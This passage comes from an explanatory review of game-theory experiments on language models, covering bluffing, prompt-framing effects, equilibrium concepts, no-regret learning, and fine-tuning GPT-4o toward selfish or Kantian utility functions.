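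These results count against equilibrium play for the stated payoffs, but they leave open whether the language models had stable preferences, because a player that dislikes lying would have a different equilibrium. The noisy-response model was also at a disadvantage because its utility formula still used the first release's payoffs and a fixed rule for estimating how often the opponent would challenge. It might do better with the right payoffs and a utility function that allows for other motives.

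Rewording the rules changed one model's bluff rate much more than another's. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the same rules, with ten games for each. GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate was 0.08 under the original description, 0.67 under a formal one and 0.65 under a minimal one. Claude Haiku's stayed between 0.58 and 0.59. The first release had reported that both models stopped bluffing under the new descriptions, because the analysis program had looked for the moves in an empty field and recorded zeros.

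The reason GPT-4o-mini's play changed is unclear. Only the original description used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of allowed claims in every round, which may have drawn attention to the higher claims. Still, an analyst would have called GPT-4o-mini honest after using the original description and a frequent bluffer after using either of the others.

### Why the precision parameter is hard to interpret

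Noisy-response models also estimate a precision, the parameter *β* in the logit choice rule. Because *β* multiplies utility, its value depends on the units, so a high value alone does not show that a player is rational. The selfish player with *β* = 1 described earlier cooperated with a known cooperator 12 percent of the time when defecting earned 5 points and cooperating earned 3. If the experimenter writes the payoffs as 50 and 30 and the player behaves the same way, the estimate of *β* falls to 0.1. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore also report *β* multiplied by the average range of utilities in a decision, which removes the units.

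This correction doesn't remove the effect of sampling temperature. A model that answers with one token picks each token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the network's score for the token and *T* is the temperature. If *z* = *cU*, where *U* is utility and *c* is a constant, the estimate of *β* will be *c*/*T*. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the estimate and reduces cooperation in the example from 12 to about 2 percent, although the network and its ranking of the outcomes don't change. If the model reasons first, temperature affects every step of the reasoning, and its effect on the final move is harder to calculate.

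Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their main data at a temperature of 1. They also tested Claude Haiku at four temperatures. Its bluff rates were between 50 and 65 percent with no clear trend, but ten games at each temperature were too few to measure the effect.

The estimate also depends on using the right utility function. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5 percent of the time, yet its estimated precision was 0, the value for a player that flips a coin. The utility function counted only a player's own points. Jia and colleagues' estimates have the same problem.

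### What a sound test should contain

A test that avoids these problems needs at least the following:

- Prices or payoffs should vary enough that random choosers almost always fail, which two twelve-token budgets do not achieve. In a game, some of the payoffs should make the textbook answer a bad one, as Bin Tareaf's 40 points for rejecting an offer did.
- Each choice should have its own conversation. Chen and colleagues sent their 25 budgets in an uninterrupted series, and Bauer and colleagues asked for five answers in one prompt, so a later answer could have followed from an earlier one.
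- The experimenter should repeat each choice with different wordings, labels and orders, and report the results separately. GPT-4o-mini looked honest under only one of three descriptions, and pooling the two orders made Foster's row players look unpredictable.
- The utility function should have to compete with simple habits, such as a fixed bluff rate or a fixed way of dividing points. The comparison should include new payoffs or wordings for which the habit and the function predict different choices, since budget data alone can't distinguish half-and-half spending from a preference.
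- The researchers should publish the full transcripts and mark unusable answers as missing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the inserted moves by comparing the recorded moves with the models' raw answers, and outsiders can make that check only if they have both.

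## Which results about games need stable utilities, and whether training can supply them

Some results about games need weaker assumptions about the players than others, so they may still apply to a model that fails a consistency test. The table sorts the main results by what must stay fixed for them to apply.

| Result | What has to stay fixed | How the players have to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium without randomizing** | Each player's ranking of outcomes | Everyone plays a best reply |
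| **Nash equilibrium with randomizing** | The sizes of utilities as well as their order | Everyone plays a best reply to the others' probabilities |
| **Folk theorems for repeated games** | Utilities in all future rounds, and the weight on the future | Players carry out their threats |
| **Quantal response equilibrium** | The sizes of utilities and the pattern of errors | Better actions are more likely |
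| **Satisficing equilibrium** | Each player's ranking of outcomes | Everyone plays one of its few best replies |
| **Evolutionary models** | Each policy, while it spreads | Successful policies gain copies |
| **No-regret learning** | The payoffs that define regret | Average regret shrinks toward zero |

### Why randomizing needs more than a ranking

When players randomize, a Nash equilibrium depends on their expected utilities, so knowing how they rank the outcomes is not enough to find it. In one version of matching pennies, the row player wins four times as much for matching on heads as for matching on tails. In equilibrium, the column player has to choose heads with a probability *q* that leaves the row player indifferent between the two actions. If the row player's utility equals the prize, 4*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* is one fifth. If it is the square root of the prize, the larger prize is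 worth only twice as much and *q* is one third, even though the row player ranks the outcomes the same way.

Some models came close to the first figure as column players. Foster found that, with reasoning turned on, Claude Haiku chose the action 19 percent of the time and Gemma 4 chose it 16 percent. But the row players in the experiment almost always went for the large prize, and the column player's best reply to that is never to choose the action. Gemini never chose it, and Qwen3.8 did so only 2 percent of the time. The equilibrium therefore didn't describe how the two sides played together, even where one side's rate looked right. This doesn't show that the models lack expected utilities, since they may have predicted each other badly.

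### Cooperation that depends on future preferences

According to folk theorems, sufficiently patient players in a game that repeats with no known end can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. They do this by threatening to punish each other later. The simplest such threat is grim trigger, which means defecting forever after the first defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger sustains cooperation between selfish players if the discount factor *δ* (the weight on the next round) is at least 0.5, as calculated earlier.

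That calculation assumes that both players will still be willing to cooperate tomorrow. Suppose instead that this willingness survives each round only with probability *s*, and that both defect forever once it lapses. Let *V* be the value of cooperating today and *W* = 1/(1 − *δ*) the value of mutual defection from now on. Then

*V* = 3 + *δ*[*sV* + (1 − *s*)*W*].

Defecting today is worth 5 + *δW*. Subtracting *W* from both values leaves 2/(1 − *δs*) for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so cooperation holds only if *δs* ≥ 0.5.

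At *δ* = 0.6, players with lasting preferences cooperate because cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. If *s* is 0.8, the value of cooperating falls to about 6.3, below the value of defecting, and cooperation collapses, since 0.6 × 0.8 is only 0.48. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any model, but they show that fairly steady players can fail the condition. If each player's willingness to cooperate survives independently with probability 0.9, both survive only 81 percent of the time, which is too low at *δ* = 0.6. A player whose own preferences never change will also defect if it doubts that the other player's preferences will last.

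Measuring *s* would require games that end at random, rather than after a known number of rounds, as is usual. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round games whose length the players knew, and reported a shift toward defection near the end. A preference that lapses could cause this shift, but so could a stable selfish one, because defection in the final round can't be punished later. With a random end, lapses should still accumulate over the rounds, but a selfish player wouldn't know which round was the last.

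### Equilibria with errors and second-best choices

Quantal response equilibrium keeps expected utility but allows for errors. In *Empirical equilibrium*, Velez and Brown (2019) study a weaker condition shared by the most popular quantal response models. If a player chooses one action more often than another, the first must have the higher expected utility, given what the others do. This condition still excludes some Nash equilibria. Suppose two players each choose Up or Down, and each gets 1 point if both choose Up and nothing otherwise. Both choosing Down is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone. But Down never earns more than Up, so a player who meets the condition won't choose Down more than half the time.

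This condition requires a player to choose options of equal utility equally often, so language models violate it when the position of an option affects their choice. For example, Claude 4.6 Sonnet favored one position when it compared identical portfolios. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a variant of quantal response equilibrium for games between people and AI systems, and its data include one-shot decisions by language models. Any such variant would need to include a term for position or average out its effect.

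Satisficing equilibrium depends on how players rank their actions, not on the sizes of their utilities. Pradelski and Tarbush define it as an outcome in which each player *i* chooses one of its *k*ᵢ best actions given what the others do. If every *k*ᵢ is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium without randomizing, which exists in only about 63 percent of games. If just one player may also choose its second-best action, an equilibrium exists in almost all games with many players.

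The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, so a *k* of 2 rules nothing out. In the one-round public goods game, which has eleven possible contributions, a *k* of 2 limits a selfish player to contributing 0 or 1 token. A contribution of 5 requires a *k* of at least 6.

The revealed-preference test uses a record of the actions available to each player and the ones they chose. Holding the other players' moves fixed turns each move into a one-person choice from a menu. The record passes if, for each player, there is a single ranking of the options that places every pick among the *k* best on its menu. If a player repeatedly faces the same three actions and the same opponent move, and picks each action at least once, the record fails for *k* = 2 because any ranking must put one of the three last. An algorithm can also find the smallest *k* for which the record passes, which would show whether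 players accept lower-ranked options as games get harder.

Nobody has reported running this test on language models. Sampling would be a problem, because a model that answers the same prompt hundreds of times may eventually pick every action, and the smallest *k* would then equal the number of actions. An experimenter could apply the test to each prompt's most frequent answer, but that would test only a summary of the model's behavior.

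### Policies that spread without preferences

Evolutionary models treat each policy, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, as a type in a population. Under replicator dynamics, the standard version, a type's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Suppose a share *c* of the population cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperators average 3*c* points and defectors average 1 + 4*c*, so defectors always earn more and cooperation dies out, whatever the players prefer.

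*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies this to games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. The population began with equal shares of three types of Kimi-K2 agent: cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff maximizers. In a coin-collecting game, the plain maximizers took over from nearly every starting mix. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses the same dynamics to study whether agent populations in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can withstand groups of hostile agents.

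These forecasts depend on each type behaving the same way when its opponents change. Huynh and colleagues offer a partial check. They trained classifiers on simulated play by four textbook strategies, some of it with 5 percent random errors, and used the best classifier to label the language models' games. The labels followed systematic patterns, but the language of the prompt sometimes affected them as much as the choice of model did. An analyst may therefore have to treat a model prompted in English and the same model prompted in Vietnamese as two types.

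The other assumption is that payoffs determine which types spread. Developers and customers decide which agents to copy, and they may not choose the ones that earn the highest payoffs. Han and colleagues compared their scaled prisoner's dilemmas with an evolutionary model in which players imitate those who earn more. Larger payoffs favor defection in that model, but the five language models they tested, taken together, moved away from constant defection as payoffs grew. They point out that this doesn't refute the evolutionary model, because their agents were fixed and no selection took place.

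### Learning without regret

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews results that replace rational players with learning rules. A player's average regret after *n* rounds is

(1/*n*)[maxₐ Σₜ *u*ₜ(*a*) − Σₜ *u*ₜ(*a*ₜ)],

where *u*ₜ(*a*) is what action *a* would have earned in round *t* and *a*ₜ is the action the player took. The player compares its total with that of the best single action, holding the others' moves fixed. If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed action. Nobody has to hold correct beliefs about anyone else.

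Simple algorithms such as exponential weights, which is more likely to choose actions with higher total past payoffs, achieve this. With *m* actions and payoffs between 0 and *h*, its expected regret per round over *n* rounds is at most 2*h*√(ln *m*/*n*). For two actions and payoffs up to 5, this bound is about 0.08 points after ten thousand rounds but 2.6 points after ten, so the guarantee is weak for the short games that most experiments use.

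The formula also leaves out retaliation. Two players who copy each other's moves and cooperate throughout earn 3 points per round, yet each has a regret of 2 per round, because defecting on a permanent cooperator would have earned 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 point more in every round, so a player's regret is never smaller than its rate of cooperation. Low regret therefore implies near-constant defection, so the theorem poorly describes the many models that keep cooperating.

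An analyst estimating preferences can also assume low regret instead of equilibrium. Hartline describes a 2015 method by Denis Nekipelov and colleagues that finds every combination of preferences and regret consistent with the recorded play. If a player always cooperates with a known cooperator and gives weight *a* to the other's points, its regret is 2 − 3*a* for any *a* up to 2/3. The record therefore fits a selfish player with a regret of 2, an altruist with *a* = 2/3 and no regret, and every combination in between. The method makes explicit how much of the behavior the analyst is attributing to error.

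Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured regret directly, mainly in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, the prompt listed what every action would have earned in past rounds, and the model chose a probability for each action in the next round. Average regret fell over time in most of the repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. It did not reliably fall when an adversary put the full loss on whichever action GPT-4 had given the higher probability, or when losses followed a noisy alternating pattern.

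The players in these games never saw the payoff table or the other side's payoffs. A model that cares about its partner would not have known how its actions affected the partner's payoffs, which may explain why models can have low regret in this prisoner's dilemma and still cooperate often elsewhere. These models are also old. Park and colleagues proposed reducing regret by training on it directly, which requires no examples of correct actions. Small networks trained this way handled both difficult sequences. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the idea to a stricter kind of regret, which also counts what a player could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Its analysis covers a single-layer network, which is far simpler than a language-model agent.

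### Training GPT-4o on a chosen utility function

Developers could also try to make the stronger assumptions true by training a model to have a particular utility function. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o, using two functions. The selfish one is the player's own expected payoff. The moral one is

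(1 − *κ*) × own expected payoff + *κ* × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy,

with *κ* set to one half. The second term represents Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this player's advantage from cooperating is (1 − *p*)/2, where *p* is its belief that the other will cooperate. It therefore never does worse by cooperating, whatever it expects.

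For each function, Lu and colleagues wrote 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, computed the best moves, and fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. They then tested the model on that game and several others. They had first tried describing the two characters in the prompt, but the model still cooperated often and its choices changed little with the payoffs.

| Behavior | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be moral |
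|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates when moving first** | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **Returns cooperation** | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Returns money in a trust game** | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| **Accepts an unequal split in an ultimatum game** | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The second row is a clear success, since a selfish player gains nothing by returning cooperation. The others are less convincing. In one game, the selfish agent believed that the other player would cooperate about half the time whichever move it made. Given that belief, cooperating first was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50, but the agent cooperated every time. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was best. A selfish player should also never return money in the trust game and should accept any split that gives it more than rejecting would. The selfish agent always rejected a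 split that would have given it 15 points, even though rejecting gave it only 10.

Estimates from all three games show the same partial shift. The moral agent was trained with a function that has a *κ* of 0.5 and no dislike of being ahead. Its estimated *κ* rose from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target, but its estimated dislike of being ahead fell only from 0.61 to 0.44. The selfish agent's *κ* should have been zero but rose to 0.17. The estimated noise also grew for both agents, so their choices followed the fitted function less closely than the original model's did.

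Outside these games, two copies of each agent set prices as competing firms for 300 rounds. The Nash price was 1.47 and the price that maximized joint profit was 1.93. One prompt emphasized long-run profit, and the other included the statement that undercutting a rival increases sales.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-run profit** | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
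| **Undercutting** | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Changing the prompt moved prices by 0.31 for the original model, 0.25 for the selfish agent and 0.20 for the moral one, so training reduced the effect of wording without removing it. The moral term in the utility function should raise prices from the selfish level, because when both firms charge the same price, each earns most at 1.93. Lu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the moral agent's low prices as Kantian. The agent may have learned to associate morality with low prices, which help customers, though its utility function does not include customers. With only three runs per condition, the smaller price differences are also uncertain.

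The agents also rated, from 0 to 100, their willingness to buy a driverless car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The selfish agent's rating was 20 for riding with a family member and 87.5 for riding with a coworker, while the moral agent's was about 66 in both cases. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to self-interest, yet the selfish agent had almost no interest in a car that would protect it. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on factual questions and improved resistance to prompts designed to bypass safety rules.

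GPT-4o is several generations old, and a larger and more varied training set might work better. In the same study, two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, played almost exactly as selfish players should, without this training. Ordinary training for reasoning can therefore bring a model's play closer to maximizing a utility function than training designed to teach one, although nobody chose the function the model ends up with.

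### Penalties for inconsistency

Andrews proposes penalizing a model when its choices don't fit any utility function, without specifying which function they should fit. A developer would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and measure how far they are from satisfying the axioms. Humans wouldn't need to judge which answers are right. The penalty for inconsistent budget choices is 1 − CCEI.

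A second penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model puts 60 percent on rain tomorrow and 60 percent on no rain. It should be willing to pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the model is sure to lose 20 cents. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of ticket face value, here 10 cents (20 cents on two one-dollar tickets). A third penalty applies when choices between uncertain payments don't fit one set of probabilities and one utility function for money. This is the closest to what is required for equilibria in which players randomize, and Andrews knows of no such test on a language model.

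A second model could search for problems that expose contradictions. Contradictions between paraphrases of a problem within one role would also count, so successful training would address the framing effects that are the biggest problem for the stable-utility view. Most evidence that training can help concerns probabilities. Andrews cites several studies in which training made models' forecasts more coherent, including one from 2025 that rewarded only accuracy. Whether a GARP penalty would make choices more coherent is untested.

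Such a penalty could also teach a habit, because a model that always spends half its budget on each side would never incur it. Varying the problems would make it harder to avoid the penalty by habit, but could not exclude every habit. Full expected utility may also be the wrong standard, because it rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, and some people would want that preference in a system that faces real uncertainty.

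### Consistent pursuit of a bad goal

Andrews accepts the main objection, that consistency does not make a goal good, and recommends the penalties only alongside other training signals. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how stable preferences can make an outcome worse. If two spiteful players each value their own points minus the other's, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0 to them, while defecting on a cooperator is worth 5. Defecting gains 5 today and loses nothing later, so grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation at any discount factor. The players' preferences never change and satisfy every axiom, but each player ends up with 1 point per round instead of 3.

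Removing an agent's inconsistency could make it more dangerous if its aims are bad, because the inconsistency may make it worse at pursuing them. The argument for the penalties is that a developer can inspect and correct a model's utility function only if the model's choices fit one. Andrews suggests estimating which utility functions fit a model's choices once it passes the tests. The developer could then check whether those functions are acceptable, although they may imply different choices in situations the tests didn't cover.
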